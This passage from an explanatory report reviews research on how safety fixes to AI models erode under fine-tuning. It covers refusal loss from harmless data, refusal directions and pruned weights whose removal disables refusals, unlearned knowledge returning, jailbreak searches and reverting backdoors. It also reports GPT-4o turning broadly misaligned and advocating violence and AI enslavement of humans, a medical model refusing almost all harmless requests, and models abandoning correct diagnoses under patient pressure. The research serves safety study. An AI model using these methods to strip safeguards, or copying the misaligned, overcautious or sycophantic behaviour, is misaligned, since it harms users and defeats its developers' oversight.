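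Errors by the AI judge are a weaker objection. If the judge made the same mistakes with and without the political words, the measured gap would be smaller than the real one. Its mistakes could create a gap only if the judge itself reacted to the words, which often appear in the code it judges.

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which showed largely the same pattern, often more strongly. A company that chose this model because it was based on Llama could have acquired the flaw from DeepSeek-R1. An ordinary test of programming ability would not have revealed it, because few testers would think to repeat the same tasks with a different customer location.

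### Safety tests for medicine and law

Developers in specialised fields know roughly what to test, but the usual safety tests cover little of it. Those tests consist mostly of blatantly harmful requests, such as asking for help with a weapon, whereas an AI assistant for pharmacists is more likely to receive a polite request to ignore an allergy warning.

In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five public derivatives of two older chat models on general and domain-specific harmful requests. The general test had 100 prompts. For medicine, the researchers used an existing set of unsafe requests, and they wrote their own sets for law (201 prompts) and finance (142 prompts). The table shows the share of harmful requests that each derivative answered.

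| Derivative | General harmful requests | Harmful requests from its own field |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% | 28.8% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% | 71.8% |

Four of the five models would pass a general test, but three of those four answered at least one in six of the harmful requests from their own field. The figures don't show that fine-tuning caused this, because Chhabra and colleagues give no results for the two chat models before fine-tuning, and the specialised requests may be harder to recognise as harmful. The failures could be inherited, old ones that have returned, or new.

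A larger study suggests that many of these failures are inherited from the base model. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave each one 270 instructions that violate medical ethics. On average, the models responded unethically to 54.4% of them. The models complied more often with instructions that sounded plausible, such as changing the settings on a life-support machine, than with openly destructive ones.

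Fourteen of the models were medical versions of general models also in the study. Seven of the fourteen were safer than their general counterparts. On average, the medical versions were 3.4 percentage points safer, a difference well within what chance could produce. Medical training taught these models medicine but did not reliably improve or damage their ethics. Most of the problem was already present in the general models. Seventeen Llama models, for instance, averaged 80.7%.

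Safety in a clinic involves both refusing bad requests and holding on to a correct judgement when a patient contradicts the evidence. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested the second ability in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, using cases such as a patient who denies any drinking when blood tests point to alcohol-related liver disease. All seven models did about equally well on tidy case descriptions. When the patient contradicted the evidence, Qwen3-8B abandoned 27.3% of its correct judgements, and a version of it fine-tuned on medical text abandoned 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 also abandoned 27.3%, and a DeepSeek model abandoned 5.9%.

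Shen and colleagues conclude that medical fine-tuning amplified a weakness the base model already had, but their sample is too small to be sure. The percentages come from 9 of 33 judgements and 14 of 28, and a gap that large between two equally good models is not rare. The more solid result is that models that behaved very differently with a difficult patient performed similarly on tidy cases, the kind found in most medical benchmarks.

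A model fine-tuned for one field can also keep roughly the same score on that field's exam while becoming less safe in other ways. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for checking fine-tuned models, describes a Llama model with about three billion weights that was trained on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions hardly changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but the share of general harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

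Losses are not always this large. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three models with one to three billion weights for healthcare, law and finance. In the two that had received proper safety training, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, the share of harmful requests answered rose by only 3.3 percentage points on average. Gemma 2 scored six to seven points lower on a standard truthfulness test after training on healthcare or finance, while Llama 3.2 scored about two points higher after training on law or finance.

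An error in an earlier version of Paramkusham's scoring made Llama's safety appear to collapse. The program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I can't", but it missed the phrase whenever the reply used a curly apostrophe. The apparent collapse disappeared after the correction. A chain that compares its assistant's refusals with the base model's should read some of the replies before believing a dramatic change.

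There is less evidence for law than for medicine. The evidence here covers only one derivative of an old model and a few very small models, none of which was tested for the mistakes lawyers worry about most, such as invented court decisions.

### When parts that pass their tests fail together

The finished product usually contains more than a model, and its parts act on one another's output. Neumann and Singh (2026) call this a "cascade" in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combination as a mental-health crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report about a passing bad mood, even though no single part did anything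 absurd.

Neumann and Singh measured no error rates, but simple arithmetic shows when the idea matters. Suppose the pharmacy assistant handles a question in five steps, each correct 97% of the time, and the chain requires 95% of every step. Assume that any error spoils the answer, that no later step repairs it, and that the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The share of correct answers is then

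0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.859

Each of the five steps passes with a 3% error rate, but the assistant is wrong 14.1% of the time if the errors are independent. If they aren't, its error rate could be anywhere from 3%, if all five steps fail on the same questions, to 15%, if no two steps fail on the same question.

A careful developer would expect errors to accumulate in this way. Cascades are more troublesome because one step can change how often the next one fails. Suppose the first step translates questions from other languages, and 30% of all questions reach the model in correct but unusual wording. If the model errs on 3% of ordinary questions and 20% of unusual ones, its overall error rate is 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 20% = 8.1%. The translations are correct, and the model passed its own test with a 3% error rate because that test used ordinary questions.

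Assuming that safety filters fail independently can make a product look much safer than it is. If two filters each miss 5% of dangerous requests and their misses are independent, 0.25% get past both. If both filters are derived from the same base model and share its blind spots, they may miss the same requests, in which case 5% get through. Because so many models descend from a few families, two filters bought from different companies can easily come from the same family.

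In their hospital study, Nakao and Takemoto found that a model and its instructions can combine badly. They added a short reminder to the instructions of the 17 least safe models, telling them to behave responsibly. The average rate of unethical responses fell slightly, from 90.1% to 84.6%, and the reminder had only a modest effect on how most models handled harmless requests. But the smaller version of MedGemma, one of Google's medical models, went from refusing 7.0% of harmless requests to 96.3%, which made it useless as a hospital assistant.

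## Does ordinary further training undo earlier fixes?

Ordinary further training can undo anywhere from almost none to nearly all of an earlier fix. The derivatives that Tan and colleagues made with light fine-tuning still refused plain harmful requests almost every time, but the small Llama model in *SafeTune* lost about a third of its refusals after training on medical conversations. Much of the difference comes from the training data and settings, and some from the kind of fix.

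### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models of the day on popular collections of harmless examples. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about pictures. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that received a 5, the most harmful score.

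| Model | Training data | Before | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Harmless data did far less damage than a deliberate attack. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples raised the rate to 91.8%. The damage from harmless data also varied by subject. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker subjects, so a tester who checked only other subjects could have missed much of the problem.

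Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with the settings in the official guide, so careless choices don't explain the result. OpenAI ran the training for GPT-3.5 Turbo and let customers set only the number of passes through the data, so the researchers could choose little else. Both models are now several generations old, though, and results from two models are weak evidence about the thousands of derivatives that people publish.

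### What public fine-tunes lost

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026), of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, tested models that other people had fine-tuned and put on Hugging Face. They used 15 public tests with 12,538 prompts and gave each model four scores out of 100, for refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general ability. For most tests, three AI models judged by majority vote whether a reply refused or complied.

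The table shows how much each model's first three scores differ from those of the chat model that Meta or Alibaba released. A minus sign means a worse score.

| Model | Made for | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyberattack help | Accepting harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 1B family** | | | | |
| Pretrained-only model | (no fine-tuning) | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
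| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling other software | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusal | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| APIGen | Calling other software | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr | General instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
| *Mean of eight* | | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 |
| **Qwen3 1.7B family** | | | | |
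| Sushi-Coder | Programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Instructions, with harmful data | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | Checking content against rules | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |
| *Mean of four* | | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 |

The eight Llama models lost 4.9 points of safety on average, but two of them, the pretrained-only model and Aegis, account for 31.6 points of the combined 39.1-point loss. The other six lost 1.3 points on average. On cyberattacks, those six improved by an average of 4.3 points, although the mean for all eight fell by 4.8.

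The pretrained-only model doesn't belong in an average of how much fine-tuning lowers scores, because it is the model that Meta's safety training started from and had no gains from that training to lose. Its score does supply the "before" measurement that most studies lack. Meta's training raised the score on these tests by 17.5 points, so a derivative that lost all the benefit of that training should fall by about that much.

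Aegis's 14.2-point drop may not be the almost complete return of the original flaw that it looks like. The search for derivatives covered both the pretrained-only and the chat version of Llama, and the published list of models gives each one's task, method and data but not which version it came from. If Aegis was built from the pretrained-only version, it had no safety training to lose and inherited its low score. Aegis also tends to give irrelevant answers. When the researchers asked for the cartoon character Pikachu's birth date, it replied with a question about the next full moon. The judges counted a similarly irrelevant reply to a harmful request as compliance.

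The Qwen family's average is even less informative. It shows no loss of safety, yet one model became 13.5 points worse and another 18.5 points better. The improved model accepted far fewer harmless requests than the original and even refused to give Pikachu's birth date, so part of its gain probably comes from refusing more requests in general. Its developers had used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a paper from Amazon, reports that this kind of training preserves safety. The Qwen result is consistent with that claim, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single model that refuses too much.

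Larger models varied just as much. Four derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B became 1.4 points safer on average, and four of Qwen3.5 27B became 2.3 points less safe. All four programming models in the study, each built on a different base model, became less safe, by 3.1 to 13.5 points. This is the most consistent pattern in the data, though it is based on only four models.

Across the different sizes, the results for the four models whose makers tried to remove refusal cast doubt on the tests themselves. Three scored 1.9, 0.3 and 6.4 points worse than their originals, and the fourth scored 3.8 points better. A good test of refusal should show a much larger difference, unless the removal had mostly failed.

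One likely reason is that the researchers began every test with the same instructions, which told the model to refuse unsafe requests. This made the comparison fair, but it may have led some models to refuse requests they would otherwise have complied with. Another weakness is that all three judges agreed on only 22.4% of 275,966 answers, while three tossed coins would all match 25% of the time. Agreement was better on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones about safety. Han and Takahashi treat the sizes of the differences as rough indications.

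They also chose well-documented and varied models from 2,688 candidates instead of drawing them at random. The audit is good evidence that losses differ greatly from one derivative to the next, but it doesn't show what a typical derivative loses. A company that downloads a derivative therefore has to test that particular model.

### How hard the training pushes

Some of the variation comes from the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples the program averages over before each step. Small batches and a high learning rate produce large, erratic steps. Qi and colleagues had already found that such settings made the loss of safety worse.

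In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause most of the damage. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Dolly, the same pairing that Qi and colleagues had tried. Changing the learning rate, batch size and related settings cut the share of harmful requests the model answered from 16.0% to 4.6%, while leaving it about as useful. Smaller steps teach the model less per pass through the data, so they used more passes. Averaging the weights over the course of training brought the rate down to about 3%.

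These figures come from a program that searches replies for typical refusal phrases, so it counts a reply as safe if the model apologises and then helps anyway, and as unsafe if the model produces nonsense. Even so, the drop is large, and the method was the same before and after. The remaining 4.6% is well above the original model's rate of under 1% in Qi and colleagues' tests, though those tests used different requests and a different judge.

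A model doesn't necessarily lose safety at a steady rate during training. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, with another model scoring the safety of its replies. The score fell from about 5 to 4 while the weights made most of their movement in a harmful direction, then dropped below 1 even though that movement had slowed. A developer who tested the model partway through and found only a small decline could greatly overestimate the safety of the finished version.

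Kim and colleagues' result conflicts, at least in tone, with *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which derives theoretical limits on how well two cautious forms of fine-tuning can preserve safety while adding ability. Both can be right, because the amount of safety or ability a developer must give up depends on the data and could be small.

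### Which harmless examples do the damage

The choice of data can matter more than the settings. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another harmless instruction collection, it answered none of the harmful test requests, and with 50,000 examples it answered 0.19%. After training on Alpaca, which is about as large, it answered 18.5%. ORCA resembled a set of safety examples slightly more than the other collections did, but the researchers considered the resemblance too weak to explain the whole difference.

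Damage can also come mainly from a small part of a dataset. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which other researchers selected 100 harmless examples whose effect on the model resembled that of harmful ones. Training on these examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The selected examples, which included many lists and mathematics questions, would pass a content filter.

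Reddy and colleagues therefore look at what an example does to the model. When a program trains on an example z, it changes the weights by

−η g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient, a list of numbers that records how quickly the model's error on z would rise if each weight increased, and η is the learning rate. Now take some unsafe answer u. For a small step, the model's error on u changes by approximately

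−η g(z)·g(u)

The dot product g(z)·g(u) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on z also lowers the error on u, which makes the unsafe answer more probable. Training on an arithmetic problem can therefore make a model more likely to give unsafe answers, even if the problem contains nothing unsafe.

The researchers applied this to Tulu 3, a widely used collection of 939,343 training examples, and compared each example with 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset. Full gradients would need far too much memory, so they used a small Qwen model, looked only at its last four blocks of layers, and compressed the results. Processing the whole collection took about an hour on eight high-end chips.

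They then removed the 20% of examples that pushed hardest towards unsafe answers and trained three other models on the rest. The table gives the success rate of an automated jailbreak search against each model, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Worst 20% removed by an AI judge | Worst 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
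| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The AI judge rated each example's content, and removing the examples it picked barely helped. Removing examples chosen by gradient lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 11 points and mostly preserved the models' abilities. It also gave the lowest success rates against a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over a conversation. Many attacks still succeeded, though. The experiment compares training on all the data with training on part of it, so it measures how much the choice of data matters, not how much of an earlier fix the training undid.

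In one set of mathematics problems, the removed examples more often contained error messages from failed Python programs. Elsewhere, the method tended to remove simple requests to write a Python function and word problems that carry quantities through a story, while keeping algebra with explicit steps. One possible explanation is that short, direct tasks teach a model to comply immediately, which would fit the losses in Han and Takahashi's four programming models. Reddy and colleagues stress, however, that they haven't tested whether these features cause the damage.

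The pharmacy chain's staff questions are of this direct kind. An employee asks about stock or a dose, and the assistant answers at once. Training on these exchanges can make the assistant refuse less, even if none of them is harmful.

### Deleted knowledge that comes back

Instead of training a model to refuse requests, a developer may want to remove something from the model, such as private information or knowledge useful for making biological weapons. "Unlearning" methods try to do this by training an existing model until it no longer produces the material.

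Further training can almost completely reverse unlearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that unlearning lowered the Yi-6B model's score on the material to be forgotten from 78.90 to 0.00. Deliberately retraining the model to restore the knowledge brought the score back to 78.21.

If a model recovers deleted knowledge after training on something else, that is stronger evidence that the knowledge was still there than if it recovers after a deliberate attack. An attacker who retrains the model on the deleted material may simply be teaching it again. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites an experiment by Deeb and Roger, who had a model unlearn the business questions in a large collection of exam questions. Fine-tuning it on other subjects, such as chemistry, brought the business answers back. Chemistry questions don't contain those answers, so the model must have kept them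 somewhere in its weights.

Ordinary training can do the same by accident. *BLUR* (2025), a set of tests for unlearning, reports that models made to forget biosecurity knowledge recovered some of it after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose data. More of it returned when the new data overlapped more with the deleted material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* finds that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. This makes an accidental return harder to foresee, because a company can check its training data for a forbidden subject but is unlikely to check for sentences structured like the deleted material.

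Sometimes a fix can be undone without any further training. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, describes a study that recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge with specially constructed prompts and no access to the weights. The survey concludes that one common family of methods suppresses knowledge instead of erasing it. Newer methods may be more durable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents one that allows significantly less knowledge to return.

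### Erased faces and forbidden pictures

Image generators show the same problem, and the results depend strongly on the erasure method. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public image generator. In one experiment, they made the model forget 100 celebrities, fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities, and then asked it for the erased ones. In another, they tried to remove violence, hate, harassment and self-harm. The table shows how often the unwanted content appeared.

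| Erasure method | Celebrities, after erasure | Celebrities, after fine-tuning | Unsafe content, after erasure | Unsafe content, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | not usable | not usable |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 40.3% | 84.8% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
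| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

With five of the seven methods, the erased celebrities reappeared in more than two thirds of the pictures after further training. UCE, which directly calculates a change to the weights that connect words with images, kept them out almost entirely. That result alone isn't enough reason to choose UCE, because it removed little of the unsafe content even before further training. Its small rise in unsafe content, from 64.9% to 67.0%, is also weak evidence of durability for the same reason. MACE did better on unsafe content, with 27.5% before and 31.9% after.

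The fine-tuning pictures showed different celebrities, but they were still portraits of famous faces, which is close to the similarity of form that *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found in text. How much returned also varied with the target. When the researchers erased the film character Iron Man, he came back in at most 37% of pictures with any method.

Erased content sometimes returned when nobody had asked for it. After fine-tuning, one model that had unlearned cars drew a car when asked for an aeroplane. A tester who checked only requests for cars would miss this.

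### A new flaw that looks like an old one

Fine-tuning can also introduce new flaws. Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one narrow task to unrelated ones, appears to be one. For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to the publisher's summary, carried in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the resulting model wrote insecure code 80% of the time. It also gave bad answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. In some answers it recommended violence, and in others it proposed that AI should enslave humans.

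A tester who compared only the original GPT-4o with the derivative would see a rise from 0% to 20% and would naturally conclude that fine-tuning had worn away the safety training.

The control experiments suggest that training on code didn't simply wear away GPT-4o's safety training. Models trained on secure code didn't develop the problem, although their training was otherwise much the same. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, also describes an experiment that kept the insecure code but added a harmless reason for it, such as a lesson on computer security, which prevented the problem. If the safety training had simply worn away, the stated reason should have made little difference.

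A model that has lost its refusals also behaves differently from the misaligned model. It helps people who ask for something harmful, whereas the misaligned model gave malicious advice to people who hadn't asked for anything harmful.

Calling the flaw new is still partly an inference, because outsiders can't test the pretrained-only version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning may well create the flaw out of what the model learned in pretraining. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to misbehave on the narrow task alone, but that general misbehaviour fits the training examples better and has more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text.

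Reddy and colleagues' gradient method can help trace such a flaw to its source. They compared 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code with harmful answers from models that had become misaligned. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, where chance would be 50%. The researchers measured this after the models had become misaligned, so the method is better suited to explaining a failure than to preventing one.

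If the pharmacy assistant began giving dangerous advice after fine-tuning, the chain could run a similar control by training a second copy of the base model on the same questions, with carefully checked answers and the same settings. If the second copy gave the same dangerous advice, the fine-tuning had probably weakened the safety training. If only the original assistant did, the chain should look for the cause in the answers in the original training data.

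## Why do fixes come off so easily?

Fixes come off easily because training usually makes a behaviour less likely without removing what produces it. It is less clear why later training makes the old behaviour likely again. Researchers have offered several explanations, and more than one can be true. Most of their experiments concern refusals, which are easy to count, so it is less certain that the results apply to biases or deleted knowledge.

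### Safety training mostly changes the opening words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained-only version, which had no safety training, normally gave a harmful answer 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. In ordinary text, people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help, so even a model without safety training usually continues the refusal. Safety training can therefore prevent most harmful answers by changing how replies begin.

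To see whether it does, the researchers compared the two versions word by word, using a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D_k = Σ P(v) log(P(v) ÷ Q(v))

The sum runs over every possible next word v. P(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives v at position k of an answer, and Q(v) is the probability that the pretrained-only model gives v after the same request and earlier words. If both models give every word the same probability at that position, D_k is zero.

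Suppose an answer to a dangerous request can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The pretrained-only model starts with "Sure" 90% of the time, and safety training cuts that to 1%, so D₁ is about 2.2. After "Sure", both models give dangerous instructions 95% of the time, so D₂ is zero. Safety training has reduced the chance of a dangerous answer from 85.5% to just under 1% by changing only the first word. If later training raises the chance of "Sure" to 50%, the chance of a dangerous answer rises to 47.5%.

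Two real models, Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, showed a milder form of this pattern. Over a set of harmful answers, the versions of each model differed much more on the first few words than on later ones. When the researchers supplied the first five words or word pieces of a harmful answer, Llama 2 continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

Qi and colleagues think ordinary safety training leads to this result because it includes few examples of replies that start badly and then recover. People who write example answers for training don't begin with dangerous instructions and then refuse. Preference training scores the model's own replies, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

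The opening words may also explain why harmless data does damage. A chat model is likely to begin a helpful reply with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but many fine-tuning examples go straight to the answer. The model's error on the opening is then large, so training makes a large correction, which may also disturb the openings of refusals. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps and had reached only 25.5% after more than 600.

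The researchers' own control experiments only partly support this explanation. They tried penalising changes to the first five words and, separately, starting with smaller training steps. In a deliberate attack with 100 harmful examples, the penalty cut the rate of harmful answers from 88.9% to 29.1%, while smaller early steps had no effect. With the conversation summaries, the penalty barely changed the rate (23.1%, compared with 23.4% without it in this set of runs), but smaller early steps cut it to 3.8%. On a third dataset, of database queries, either change was enough. Large early steps therefore seem to matter at least as much as the opening words when the data is harmless.

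Training can also affect more than the start of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard form of preference training with one that presents the examples in stages. It measures how strongly training suppressed each word of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th positions, suppression averaged 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one, so even the standard method had some effect that far into an answer.

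A model that has begun a harmful answer may still register the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a simple classifier can tell harmful answers from harmless ones by the model's internal activity, and that this gets easier as the answer goes on. The signal is clear only at the special markers that normally open the assistant's turn, which the researchers inserted partway through the answer. This suggests that the link between recognising harm and refusing is what is shallow.

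### Refusal depends on a small part of the model

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the fix in the weights of two Llama 2 chat models. They estimated how much each weight contributed to refusing harmful requests and how much it contributed to ordinary tasks. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusals but not much for anything else. Removing them raised the success rate of harmful requests from zero to over 90%, while the models did nearly as well as before on ordinary tests.

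If the fix occupies so little of the model, later training could plausibly damage it by accident. But 3% of a model with seven billion weights is still about 210 million weights, and the experiment removed them deliberately, whereas ordinary fine-tuning doesn't target them.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea more directly by freezing the important weights and then trying to undo the safety training with cheap fine-tuning of the rest. Freezing helped only when the fine-tuning was slight. With more training, the models became unsafe anyway, which shows that refusal can fail without damage to those weights. The researchers suggest that the training had created new routes around the frozen part.

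Related work looks at the model's internal activity rather than its weights. Researchers can treat the numbers that a layer produces for a prompt as a point in space. The refusal direction runs from the average point for harmless requests to the average point for harmful ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing this direction from a chat model's activity largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The paper concludes that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

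Later work found several refusal directions rather than a single one. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including declining to help with crime, saying that a question is incomplete, and pointing out that a model has no body. They compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In a Gemma model, the cosines were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and a few pairs were close to right angles.

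Adding any of the eleven directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, including how often it wrongly refused harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal and the reason given. Removing a direction had a more selective effect. Without the direction for safety refusals, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, but it still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

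*Minionese* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, summarises two further corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for recognising harmful requests and another for refusing them, so a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing a request that it still recognises as harmful.

The original finding still holds in that changing one direction can switch most safety refusals on or off, but it was too strong as a description of how refusal works. A tester who finds the refusal direction intact in a derivative can't conclude that the derivative refuses, because later training may have changed how the model uses that direction.

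### Later layers still work with the old model's activity

Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found in *Representational Inertia* that a fine-tuned model's layers can usually still use what the earlier version of the model computed. They took a fine-tuned model and, partway through its layers, replaced its internal activity with what its predecessor produces for the same prompt. The remaining fine-tuned layers then finished the answer. In most cases they produced fluent text of the kind the predecessor would have written, and did not restore what fine-tuning had taught.

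Refusal was tested in six safety-trained models, with the pretrained-only version of each as its predecessor. Refusals fell almost to zero in two models and by about half in three. In the sixth, they fell to the level of its predecessor, which already refused often. Refusals had fallen halfway by a point between about 31% and about 88% of the way through the layers, depending on the model.

If the substitution comes 88% of the way through, the old model has already done most of the computation, so we would expect the answer to resemble the old model's. The result at 31% is more surprising because over two thirds of the layers that produced the answer were fine-tuned. However, one of the two models with such an early reversal was Llama 2, and about half of its altered responses were gibberish or otherwise unusable. The researchers excluded those, so the Llama 2 figures are based on fewer answers.

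Disruption alone doesn't explain the reversal. At the layer where Llama 2's behavior switched, its refusal rate was 28% with the predecessor's activity but 98% with random disturbances of the same size. Activity taken from unrelated text produced gibberish rather than harmful answers.

The same thing happened when the predecessor was the better model. A model that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 35.6% of unrelated questions. Replacing its activity at one middle layer with its clean predecessor's reduced this to 5.0%, although its medical advice still scored well below the clean model's (58 against 82 out of 100). Backdoors reverted too, but only when the substitution was made around 70% of the way through the model or later. So the later layers stay compatible with earlier behaviour, whether good or bad.

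The result is harder to interpret for deleted knowledge. Three models that had unlearned dangerous biology answered test questions about as well as the original model once they received the original's activity. But the original still had the knowledge, so its activity may have supplied the answers. Sharma and Trivedi checked this with a calculation that used only the unlearned model. It recovered part of the lost score, which suggests that the model had kept some of the knowledge.

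These experiments show that the old behaviour needs very little rebuilding, since most of the mechanism behind it still works. For the flaw to return, ordinary fine-tuning would have to push the model's activity back towards its old state. The experiments involved no further training, so they don't show whether this happens.

### Elasticity and the weight of pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a reason why a model might revert after a fix. They call it elasticity and derive it from the mathematics of data compression.

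A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a word the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. A word with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model on several datasets is like looking for one code that stores them all in as few bits as possible. If the model has limited capacity, the best code favours the largest dataset, because a small saving per word there saves more bits in total than a large saving per word on a small dataset.

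Let D₁ be the pretraining text, D₂ the much smaller safety data, and D₃ a still smaller set of new examples. Ji and colleagues prove that, as D₃ grows, the cost of storing D₂ rises faster than the cost of storing D₁:

rate of loss on D₂ ≈ c × (size of D₁ ÷ size of D₂) × rate of loss on D₁

where c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and that the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the safety data. New training that costs a barely noticeable 0.001 bits per word on the pretraining text would then cost a whole bit per word on the safety data. An extra bit means that the model gives each word of its refusals half the probability it did before. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

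The theorem proves less than the name suggests. It shows that the model gets worse at predicting both datasets, but much faster for the small one. This means the model quickly forgets its safety training, which can happen without the model moving any closer to its pretraining.

The proof also treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets together, in proportion to their size, which is not how developers train models. Taken literally, this would make safety training almost useless from the start. If the pretraining text always complied with a certain request, the safety data always refused it, and there was 1,000 times as much pretraining text, the model would refuse about once in a thousand times. Real chat models refuse nearly every plain harmful request, because safety training comes last and has far more influence than its size implies.

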